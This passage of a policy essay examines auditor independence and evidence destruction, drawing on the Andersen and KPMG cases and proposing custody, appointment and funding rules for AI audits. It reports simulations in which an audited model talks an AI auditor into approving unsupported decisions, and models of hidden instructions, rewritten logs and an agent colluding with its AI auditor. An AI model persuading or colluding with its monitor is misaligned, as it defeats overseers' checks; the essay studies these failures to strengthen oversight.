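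This is compatible with what happened in Gujarat, where auditors became more honest as soon as the rules changed. Someone who reports a reading without taking it knows that the figure is invented, and checks and bonuses can stop that kind of cheating. They may do less about an auditor who looks at all the evidence and sincerely finds for the client. In the invoice case, an auditor hired by the operator and another hired by the supplier might read the same three closed alerts and honestly disagree about whether recognising the supplier's name was enough of a check.

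AI audits depend heavily on such judgements, so the psychological findings probably apply to them too, though nobody can infer the size of the bias from a game about a fictional company. The findings also suggest that a flat fee won't remove the bias if evaluators still see the developer as their client. Keeping evaluators and developers apart may not be enough either. In a third experiment, agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for those who did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

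### Why disclosing the conflict may not help

Disclosure is the easiest response to a conflict of interest, and AI evaluators have made a point of disclosing theirs. Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein criticised disclosure in a 2002 article that Management And Accounting Web summarises. They argued that readers can't accurately allow for a conflict they have been told about, and that disclosure could make the auditor more biased. An auditor who has warned everybody may feel freer to favour the client. Cain also lists disclosure's shortcomings, but Moore and Loewenstein supervised his dissertation, so his agreement provides little independent confirmation.

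A reader who knows that OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing still can't tell how much to discount the conclusions, if at all, and if the bias is unconscious, Transluce couldn't tell either. Disclosing what evidence is missing is more useful than disclosing who paid, because readers can then see which conclusions to doubt.

### When the auditor is another AI

An AI model has no career to protect and no fee to lose, so a company might hope to avoid conflicts of interest by having one model audit another. Rohit Krishnan, a writer on technology and economics, tested this in simulations he published in 2026 in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon). He built 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules and disclosing models' weaknesses. In each, the audited model had some evidence for its decision, but not quite enough to satisfy the policy.

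The auditing model first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited model could then reply, and the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted it as a failure when the auditor objected at first but then approved the decision, with or without caveats, even though the reply contained no new evidence.

That happened in 12% of cases. The auditor had usually spotted the missing evidence but accepted the argument that a disclosure or later testing would make up for it. When Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence, the rate fell to 4%. All the remaining failures were in cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses. They were concentrated where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning, and so could address its exact doubt.

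When the audited model couldn't reply, the auditor didn't wrongly approve any of 25 cases. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because an auditor with a true failure rate of 12% would still get through 25 cases without a mistake about 4% of the time. Krishnan published the results himself. He doesn't name the models or say how many cases his 12% and 4% figures are based on, so the test is hard to repeat. He also didn't vary who chose or paid for the auditor, so the simulations are evidence about persuasion. They fit what METR's investigators said about the credulous AI tool they used at OpenAI.

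Krishnan concludes that audit independence depends on the system around the auditing model and "is not a property of the model" itself. If operators choose the model, write its instructions and decide what the model can see, they can make it more lenient by changing a few lines of text.

Krishnan suggests a rule for when an auditor may change its mind. If it objects that something is unproven, it may approve the decision only after it receives evidence on that point or withdraws the requirement and explains why. In the invoice case, an AI reviewer that had objected to the missing purchase order could not close the alert just because the purchasing agent called the supplier an old and trusted partner. He admits that the rule is strict, since a good explanation should sometimes change an auditor's mind even without new facts. An operator could apply it more loosely and still record both verdicts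 and the reply between them, so that a back-checker could see every case in which a reply had persuaded the auditor to change its verdict.

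## When an operator gains by destroying or never keeping evidence

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's to test whether an operator will keep a record of its own mistake. Such an experiment would be hard to run because researchers can't count records that were successfully destroyed. Simple arithmetic can still show when an operator has an incentive to destroy a record, and a few court and disciplinary cases show what auditors did with records about themselves.

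### The price of a missing record

The model here is only an illustration, with invented figures. An operator holds an embarrassing record and has to decide whether to destroy it.

- *L* is the operator's loss if the record surfaces, including damages and departing clients.
- *q* is the chance that the record surfaces if the operator keeps it.
- *r* is the chance that somebody detects the destruction.
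- *P* is the penalty for destroying it.

Keeping the record costs the operator *q* × *L* on average. Destroying it costs *r* × (*P* + *L*) on average, assuming that detection brings the loss *L* as well as the penalty *P* because courts and clients then think the worst. The operator therefore does at least as well by keeping the record when *r*(*P* + *L*) is at least *qL*.

Suppose *L* is $10 million and *q* is 0.5, so that keeping the record costs $5 million on average. If the chance of detection, *r*, is 0.1, the penalty must be at least $40 million to make keeping the record worthwhile. If *r* is 0.4, $2.5 million is enough. Raising the chance of detection fourfold therefore cuts the required penalty by a factor of sixteen, and once *r* is as high as *q*, no penalty is needed. This is the main argument for measures that raise *r*, such as giving witnesses signed summaries of the log.

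The penalty has to be higher if an operator that is caught doesn't also incur the loss *L*. Accountants may find that a note is missing but be unable to prove what it said, so the operator pays only *P*. The penalty would then have to be $50 million at the lower chance of detection and $12.5 million at the higher one.

Large fines also have a practical limit, because an operator worth $5 million can't pay $40 million. The person who deletes the record may not care much about the operator's losses either. A manager who expects to lose her job over a record may delete it even if the operator would be better off keeping it. The threat of prison could deter her even if a fine on the operator would not.

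### Never writing it down

The operator's third option is never to make the record, but it has to decide this before it knows whether the record would ever hurt anyone.

Suppose reviewers' notes are worth $30,000 a year to the operator because supervisors use them to correct mistakes. Each year, the notes also have a 1% chance of containing something that could cost the operator $10 million. As before, *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1.

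With no penalty for destruction, the operator would destroy the damaging notes and face an average loss of $1 million. At a 1% chance each year, that loss costs an average of $10,000 a year, so the notes are still worth writing. If the legislature sets a penalty of $40 million, destroying the notes becomes as expensive as keeping them, at $5 million, and the average yearly cost rises to $50,000. The notes now cost more than they are worth, so the operator tells its reviewers to stop writing them, and the penalty prevents the destruction of evidence only by preventing its creation.

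An operator whose notes were worth $60,000 a year to it would go on writing them, and the penalty would make it keep the damaging ones too. So a harsh penalty works well for records the operator needs in its daily work, but badly for records that mostly help outsiders, such as a reviewer's account of why she had doubts.

Even a small penalty for failing to record could solve this. In the example, a 20% chance each year of a $100,000 fine would be enough to make recording the better choice for the operator. But somebody would first have to specify what the reviewers should write down. A rule that requires a reason for closing each alert, for instance, won't capture an informal conversation about whether the alerts are worth reading.

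### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Besides auditing Enron, Arthur Andersen sold it internal auditing and consulting. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of that for work other than the main audit. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning, the firm should have given up Enron rather than risk losing its other clients. But David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, earned more than $1 million for his work, and his career depended on Enron much more than the firm did.

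Enron's chief executive resigned in August 2001, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), published on Justia. That month an Enron accountant also warned Duncan of looming problems, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, opened an informal investigation. Andersen formed a crisis team that included one of its own lawyers, Nancy Temple. On 9 October she wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".

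The next day Michael Odom, a partner who supervised Duncan, urged 89 employees at a training meeting, ten of them from the Enron team, to follow the firm's document retention policy. If they destroyed something under the normal policy and somebody sued the next day, he said, "that's great", because anything that might have interested someone would be "gone and irretrievable". On 12 October Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.

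Andersen learned on 19 October that the SEC had written to Enron asking for documents. The next day, Temple told the crisis team to make sure to follow the policy, and on 23 October Duncan gave the same instruction to the Enron team. Staff then destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic files. One partner told Duncan that it "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to be shredding. Duncan began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of one of the firm's forensic investigators, who warned him to keep such papers. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

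None of the reminders told staff to break the policy, which prohibited destroying related information when litigation was threatened and referred staff to a separate procedure for investigations "judged likely". A careful reader might have taken Temple's reminder as an instruction to stop shredding, but staff who had heard Odom's speech had reason to take it as encouragement to shred.

Andersen disclosed the destruction in January 2002, and in March prosecutors charged it with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from official proceedings. The jury deadlocked after seven days, then convicted the firm in June after three more. The court fined Andersen $500,000, but losing its clients was a much greater punishment. Many had left before the verdict, and at the end of August Andersen gave up its licences to practise.

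In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions. The statute punished only people who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others, which the Court read as requiring them to be conscious of doing wrong. The judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's request, the judge had also left out the word "dishonestly", so the jury could convict without finding dishonesty if the firm had merely meant to "impede" an investigation. The instructions also didn't require the jury to link the shredding to a particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

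The Court sent the case back without ruling that the shredding was lawful or that Andersen was innocent. The government chose not to retry the firm, which had almost ceased to exist. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty to witness tampering, later withdrew his plea.

Andersen lost far more than the model's $40 million, but the risk of such a loss didn't stop its staff from destroying evidence. A penalty deters only people who expect to suffer it, and the staff may have thought that detection was unlikely or that a written policy made the destruction safe. Duncan may also have worried more about his own position than about the firm's.

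### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, between Andersen's conviction and its closure. The older law punished anyone who persuaded others to shred documents but not the person who shredded them, as SCOTUSblog explains in its account of *Fischer v. United States*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about the same group of laws. The new Act made the shredding itself a crime too.

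It also created a broader offence, section 1519 of the federal criminal code. Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a matter within a federal department's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison. The matter need not have begun, because the section covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. The Justice Department notes that prosecutors don't have to prove corrupt persuasion.

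Section 1519 isn't limited to accountants. If the operator in the invoice case deleted its reviewers' notes to obstruct an FBI investigation of the fraud, the people responsible could face charges. If they deleted the notes only to defeat a lawsuit by the manufacturer, the section would probably not apply, because a private dispute is not normally within a federal department's jurisdiction.

A separate section requires accountants who audit listed companies to keep their audit papers for five years. Those who knowingly and willfully fail to do so face up to ten years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Destruction of corporate audit records*. The SEC then extended the period to seven years, which is still the rule according to eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*.

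The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions, as well as papers that support them. For example, if a specialist at the firm's head office writes a memo criticising a client's accounting, the firm must keep the memo even if the partner in charge disagrees with it. State accountancy boards supported this requirement because their lawyers had often complained of receiving only the documents that backed up the final report.

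California's AB 1405 has no equivalent wording, so an AI auditor might be free to discard such a memo. Even if discarding it broke the law, the auditor would risk much less than an accountant who did the same. The sanctions in the text that CalMatters reproduces are removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another authority.

Even the SEC's rule doesn't require auditors to keep copies of everything they read on a client's premises, and the SEC decided not to make the client keep track of that material either. Illinois's audits of AI developers have the same gap.

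More importantly, the rule doesn't require auditors to create any records. Professional standards already required them to document their procedures, evidence and conclusions, but left them some judgement about how much to write. The SEC first proposed that auditors keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. One commenter warned that this could discourage auditors from asking legitimate questions. An accounting firm estimated that legal requests for documents, and the resulting damages, could raise the cost of its audits by 5% to 20% a year.

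The SEC called that estimate speculative, and the firm had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The SEC also dropped the phrase "cast doubt", mainly so that nobody would think the rule covered typing errors and passing remarks. The comments show that people in the profession saw the problem in the model, where people are discouraged from keeping records because somebody may use them, but they aren't evidence that auditors wrote less.

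As a remedy, one commenter suggested that courts should assume an auditor hadn't done any work it hadn't documented, unless the auditor could prove otherwise. The SEC didn't adopt the idea. It replied that professional standards and its new rule should already ensure documentation of every significant matter, and that an auditor who left such work undocumented would generally be breaking one or the other. Applied to the invoice case, the commenter's rule would treat an alert closed without a reason as one that nobody had checked. The operator would then have an incentive to make its reviewers write something down, although they might write only "known supplier".

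### Altered audit papers at KPMG

The new laws didn't end tampering. One of the best-known cases since then involved KPMG, another of the largest accounting firms. Its audits had done badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to oversee auditors. Some of KPMG's senior staff obtained the board's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. They then oversaw a programme to review and revise the papers for certain audits after KPMG had issued its reports.

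KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty covered cheating in internal training exams as well as altering the papers. Prosecutors and regulators had pursued five former KPMG officials individually the year before.

In the model's terms, KPMG learned from the stolen lists which audit files had a high *q*. Most files would have stayed in the archive, but inspectors were going to read the listed ones, so those were worth improving. Inspections make destruction riskier only if the auditor can't tell in advance which records an inspector will want.

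A smaller case suggests that tampering can go on for years. Heber Maughan, an audit partner, created, changed and backdated papers for five audits and gave them to inspectors in 2020 and 2023. When the PCAOB opened an investigation, he gave its investigators the same altered papers and more from three other audits, according to the board. In February 2025 the PCAOB fined him $10,000 and permanently barred him, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes*. The bar probably cost him far more than the fine.

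Enforcement has since weakened. Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the SEC and the PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 the year before, while total penalties fell from $52.2 million to $17.9 million. Ho's *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (2026) reports that the PCAOB then issued no enforcement orders between January and 21 July 2026. These figures cover every kind of misconduct, and regulators may have found less of it. But if auditors conclude that regulators are looking less hard, they will lower both *r* and *P* in their calculations, even though the law hasn't changed.

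### Lawful deletion and legal holds

Operators delete most records for reasons other than hiding evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for its purpose, so an operator that kept an agent's log forever could be fined over the personal data in it. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances, but this right has an exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims. Privacy law doesn't give the operator a reason to delete the notes about the forged invoice once a claim is likely.

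Deletion also improves security, since thieves can't steal a deleted record. And it saves money on storage and on searching old files when somebody sues. During the debate over the SEC's rule, one large accounting firm said that its document storage already cost about $4.5 million and that the cost would double if it had to keep all the financial data it received from clients. The SEC replied that the rule didn't require this.

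For these reasons companies set schedules for how long to keep each type of record. They usually call these retention policies, although *To Shred or Not to Shred* (Chase, 2003) observes that "retention" and "destruction" policies are essentially the same thing. The Supreme Court cited that article in the Andersen case. The Court accepted that companies write such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and said that a manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

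A legal hold suspends the schedule when circumstances stop being ordinary. In American courts, a party must generally preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. In the invoice case, the hold would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer's accountants discover the forgery and tell the operator.
2. The operator's lawyers list the records that could matter, including the alerts, the reviewers' notes, internal messages and the budget papers.
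3. Technical staff switch off automatic deletion for those records, and the lawyers tell employees in writing not to delete anything themselves.
4. Somebody checks that the deletion has stopped.
5. The operator lifts the hold when the dispute is over, and the normal schedule resumes.

The second and fourth steps matter because an email telling people to keep documents doesn't stop a program that deletes them every night.

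If a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved and can't replace, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable or deciding the case against the party. The model's assumption that detection brings the loss *L* is therefore realistic only when the opponent can prove intent.

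A routine deletion schedule makes that difficult. If the operator deletes reviewers' notes after ninety days and the accountants find the forgery after four months, there are no notes left to preserve. The operator can admit the deletion and point out that it treats every client's notes the same way. An operator that expects most frauds to come to light after three months could have picked ninety days for that reason, and nobody could prove it unless someone had written the reason down.

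The operator also controls much of the evidence about when it expected a dispute. Investigators could show what Andersen expected in October 2001 because Temple had written it in her notes. If the operator's manager realised in the sixth week that the bank details were false and mentioned this only by telephone, the operator could later say that it first learned of the fraud from the accountants.

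An investigator ought to be suspicious if an operator shortened its retention schedule just after an incident, or started enforcing one that staff had ignored for years. The same goes for an operator that keeps records of approvals for seven years but deletes records of doubts after ninety days. None of these proves a bad motive, because an incident can also alert a company to how much sensitive data it holds. But they are reasons to ask who chose the schedule and what they knew at the time.

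### Records that help the operator

So far the model includes only the harm that a record can do, but records can also clear the operator. If a reviewer had called the supplier on the number in the manufacturer's files and noted who confirmed the new bank details, that note would be the operator's best defence. Records can also support claims against others. They might prove that the manufacturer refused the operator's request for a lower spending limit, or that the agent's developer ignored a report of the same fault.

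Good records may also win business. A manufacturer choosing between two operators should prefer the one that promises to keep its notes for seven years and let the client read them after a loss. An operator that admits a mistake may keep a client that would have left if the client had discovered the mistake itself. But admitting a mistake doesn't always bring leniency. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes an accounting firm that discovered some of its audit work hadn't been done and reported this to the PCAOB. The board still charged the firm with failing to have adequate quality controls.

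These benefits may be enough to make an operator keep all its notes rather than delete them all. Suppose it has twenty disputes with clients. In fifteen of them the notes save it $100,000 each, and in the other five they cost it $200,000 each. Keeping everything leaves it $500,000 better off than deleting everything. But if it could wait for each dispute to start and delete only the damaging notes, it would be $1.5 million better off than if it deleted everything, provided nobody noticed.

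The usefulness of records is therefore a good reason to make them, but only a weak reason not to delete some selectively. Still, the operator has a reason to hesitate, because a court that learns of five deleted notes may stop believing the other fifteen.

### Would the operator keep the three notes?

Suppose the notes reading "known supplier" still exist when the accountants call. The manufacturer wants its $400,000 back, and the operator fears losing another $1.6 million in contracts if its other clients learn how the reviewers closed the alerts, so *L* is $2 million.

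The manufacturer knows about the alerts and will ask who closed them and why. That makes the notes likely to surface, but it also makes their absence easier to notice. For the budget papers, which the manufacturer has never heard of, both chances are small. Some invented probabilities show the difference:

| Record | Chance it surfaces if kept (*q*) | Chance that destruction is detected (*r*) | Penalty needed |
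|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' notes, no witness | 0.8 | 0.3 | $3.3 million |
| Reviewers' notes, with a witness | 0.8 | 0.9 | None |
| Budget papers | 0.05 | 0.01 | $8 million |

The notes help the operator only a little. They prove that a person closed each alert, which helps if the manufacturer claims that nobody looked. A court that found the alerts without any notes might believe that claim. The notes might also support an argument that the manufacturer shares the blame, if its own files listed the supplier as trusted. But neither point excuses three reviewers for ignoring new bank details. Without a witness or a large penalty, an operator that cared only about money would probably delete the notes.

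Its employees may want the notes kept. Timestamped notes could show that a reviewer had forty seconds for each alert, which would help her if the operator tried to blame her personally. She therefore has a reason to tell somebody if the notes disappear, and her presence raises *r* for an operator that plans to destroy them.

She can't do the same for the budget papers if she has never seen them. Only the managers who asked for more reviewers and the funder who refused have seen them. A manager who asked has some reason to keep a copy, since it would show that the understaffing was someone else's decision. If the managers never asked, or asked only by phone, there is no written request for the operator to destroy.

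## Rules that can bind the operator

An operator that could save money by deleting its reviewers' notes needs rules to stop it. These rules depend on one another, because an honest auditor can't work out what happened from a log that someone has rewritten, and even a perfect log achieves little if the person who reads it reports to the manager who ignored the alerts. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models this dependence.

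### The weakest of three grades

One grading scheme scores an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and how much tampering the evidence would reveal.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Tampering the evidence would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its own staff review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | None; it is the agent's own account |
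| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Another vendor's model and tools; at most a shared cloud | Later changes by anyone, through a log with witnesses |
| 3 | An outside organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records forged from the start, through attested hardware |

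If an AI auditor is built on the same model as the purchasing agent, a hidden instruction in a supplier's message that fools the agent will tend to fool the auditor too. Buying the agent and the auditor from different vendors helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent opinions.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone can exploit a single weakness to get an undeserved clean report. Even a regulator-appointed auditor therefore scores 0 if it uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account of events.

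Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the model to an imaginary agent that, much like the manufacturer's, matches invoices with orders. Each percentage is the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the agent missed.

| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice with a new payee | Rewritten log | Agent and AI auditor secretly cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
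| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Hired firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Hired firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's appointee, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
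| Regulator's appointee, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

Each percentage is the product of three numbers. The first is the share of its findings that the auditor reports, which is 60% if it works inside the company, 90% if the company hires it and 100% if a third party appoints it. The second is the share of faults caught. An AI auditor catches 9.9% of what the agent missed at the lowest technology grade and 85.9% at the highest, but a simple rule always spots the duplicate invoice and a witnessed log always exposes a rewrite. The third is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal that kind of fault and 0 if it isn't. The internal team's 5.9% is 0.6 × 9.9% × 1.

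Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the hired firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if its technology is less independent than they supposed. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors would find on their own. It is not evidence that outside appointment makes auditors more honest, because Ghanem and Al-Bander built that assumption into the 60%, 90% and 100% figures.

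The model is more useful for showing how the rules interact. Appointing a better auditor doesn't help catch a rewritten log if the evidence can't reveal the rewriting. The total grade can also mislead. The internal team with different technology and attested records has a total of 1, yet its worst result, 51.6%, is better than the 45.8% of an audit that scores 2 on everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

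### Separate custody from judgement

In the invoice case, the operator stores the reviewers' notes and would also explain to the manufacturer what went wrong. A contract could instead give the records to a custodian, a firm that stores them but does not decide what they prove. The custodian closed no alerts, so the words "known supplier" would not embarrass it. Using a custodian mainly prevents the operator from changing or deleting records after a dispute begins.

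The custodian may come to depend on whoever pays it. An operator that signs the storage contract can threaten to switch custodians, and a manufacturer that signs it may ask the custodian to delete the record of the spending limit. Requiring both companies to sign off on any deletion is safer, because their interests usually clash. For a record that embarrasses both, a third signature would help, perhaps the insurer's. These rules can't preserve a telephone call that nobody wrote down.

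### Appointment by a third party

If a third party chooses the auditor, the auditor has less reason to overlook or leave out evidence that embarrasses the audited company. Randomly assigning auditors was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest.

The rule works only if whoever appoints the auditor has no stake in the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade to an auditor appointed by an insurer. But an insurer facing a claim for the $400,000 has a stake, and so does a regulator that may have missed a warning. For a private dispute, an arbitration body with no stake in the loss would be a better choice. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that auditors who meet their top standard for control "barely exist".

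### Pooled funding

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move on from a company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to the audit fees of large listed companies.

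Under this plan, a developer couldn't punish a harsh report by withholding the next fee, so assessors would have less reason to leave findings out. But the fund would be voluntary, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money. A few companies would supply most of the budget and could jointly cut it. Even companies that paid in full could show the assessors very little.

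A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving and can free an auditor from its clients, but it can also leave the auditor dependent on the officials who set the levy. The PCAOB, which inspects American auditors, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year and cut it by 9.4% for 2026, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC's chairman said the cut didn't make the PCAOB's mission less important.

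In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also consider having insurers, regulators or business customers pay for audits. They are most interested in insurers and regulators but recommend no model, because there is little evidence on any of them. They wanted the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The paper's several dozen authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might benefit from better funding for evaluators.

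### Shares, consulting and limits on revenue

An auditor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money by reporting a fault there, no matter who pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They don't extend the ban to the whole team because many AI experts own such shares, and former employees of private companies often can't sell quickly. A ban on direct holdings also would not cover auditors who own the company's shares through an investment fund.

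They would also keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, publish auditors' affiliations and standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. No single client should provide too much of an auditor's income. Other fields usually set the warning threshold at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor with six equally valuable clients gets nearly 17% from each, so a firm that specialised in the most powerful models would probably have too few clients to stay below either threshold. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher one.

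All these rules weaken an auditor's reasons for protecting the audited company, but not the operator's reasons for protecting itself. An operator that owned no shares in the manufacturer and did no consulting for it would still want to get rid of its reviewers' notes.

### Cooling-off periods and the KPMG leak

A cooling-off period bars auditors from joining a company soon after they have audited it. Inspectors need the same rule, as the events behind KPMG's altered audit papers suggest. In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, and KPMG's leaders pressed for better results. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) sets out what its staff alleged happened next:

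1. KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB team that inspected it. He took with him a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect in 2015.
2. He asked a friend at the board for another confidential document. She sent it while she was seeking a job at KPMG, which hired her a few months later.
3. In March 2016 another inspector, who had just missed a promotion, read her the names of twelve KPMG clients over the telephone. He leaked more plans in 2017, while seeking a job at KPMG himself.

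A two-year ban on inspectors joining firms they had inspected would have removed the immediate reward of a job, but it might not have stopped the inspector who was angry about his promotion. Long bans also shrink the supply of experts, which is already small in AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

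Criminal law turned out to be a weak deterrent against leaking inspection plans. Six people pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but judges later threw out every conviction, the last in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). King & Spalding explains that prosecutors had charged fraud involving property, then conceded they hadn't proved the plans were property. A law that creates inspectors for AI auditors should therefore make leaking inspection plans an offence in itself.

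### Copies in independent custody

When the leaked 2015 list reached KPMG's managers, the firm had already locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and it appears that nobody changed them. The leaked 2016 list arrived during the 45 days KPMG allowed staff to finish assembling the files, and managers had staff re-examine the papers for seven banks and suggest revisions. One comparison doesn't prove that locking made the difference, but it is a good reason to send the custodian a copy of each note when the reviewer closes the alert, not at the end of the month.

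An independent copy also protects against short retention schedules, because the operator's ninety-day rule doesn't apply to it. But the copy may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. No integrity test would have revealed the problem, because a hash of part of a page is still a valid hash.

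The same company found that 294 of 298 changed pages had kept the same length. A custodian therefore has to compare the contents of files rather than their sizes, because an operator could replace "known supplier" with "phone verified" without changing the length of the note.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the recording finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. They also warn that durable copies keep more personal data, and suggest protecting only the records that an audit's conclusions depend on. That is sensible for privacy, but the operator shouldn't choose those records, because it could leave out embarrassing ones.

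### A right to publish, with a referee for redactions

An auditor who has read everything may still be unable to disclose it without a contractual right to publish, subject to the company's objections to particular passages. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration or, once one exists, a standards body. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce can appeal only to the company's executives or a committee of its foundation's board.

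METR has already done part of a referee's job by reading an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and telling the public whether the redactions were reasonable, but it could not reverse them. A referee would need that power, and both sides should choose the referee before they know what they will disagree about. If the manufacturer wanted its spending limit removed from the report as a business secret, the referee could let the report say that the limit allowed a payment of $400,000 without stating the limit itself.

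A dispute can also delay a report until nobody cares about it, so the auditor should be free to publish the undisputed parts in the meantime. A referee can't rule on a record the company never showed the auditor. Brundage and colleagues think that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet technically feasible.

Auditors may also soften a report for fear of being sued over it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as someone remains liable for harm.

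### Protected channels for employees

Employees can reveal practices that nobody recorded and files that the company withheld. Compliance Week reports that prosecutors brought charges over the KPMG leak after an internal whistleblower noticed the scheme. The PCAOB later set up its own ethics tip line.

A reporting channel is most useful if it bypasses the managers whom a report would embarrass. A reviewer who has forty seconds for each alert needs to reach the custodian or an outside investigator rather than the manager who set her workload. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

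Retaliation is hard to prove, as the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows. A rule could require employers to prove their reason for dismissing anyone within a year of that person making a report. This would not help when only a few managers know about a record and all of them want it kept secret.

### When the operator closes or changes hands

Records can be lost if the operator goes out of business. Arthur Andersen and DigiNotar both collapsed soon after their failures became public. A firm in liquidation has little reputation left to protect by keeping records, and may have no money to store them.

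A sale can be worse if the buyer is the audited company, because it also acquires the auditor's evidence against it. This is plausible, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which is now one of its four assessors.

The operator should therefore pay for storage in advance, and the contract should specify who receives the records and encryption keys if the operator closes or changes owners. It should also specify that the operator doesn't own the custodian's copies, because a liquidator might otherwise try to sell them.

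### Who inspects the operator

Somebody has to check that the operator follows these rules. Brundage and colleagues want legislators to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. The nonprofit could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. To make it harder to capture, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them.

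Besides using the leaked lists, KPMG paid a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose. The SEC alleged that managers told their new recruit to share what he knew with the consultant. An inspector of AI auditors could prevent prediction by choosing audits at random, and could make leaks useless by drawing the sample only after the custodian has the files.

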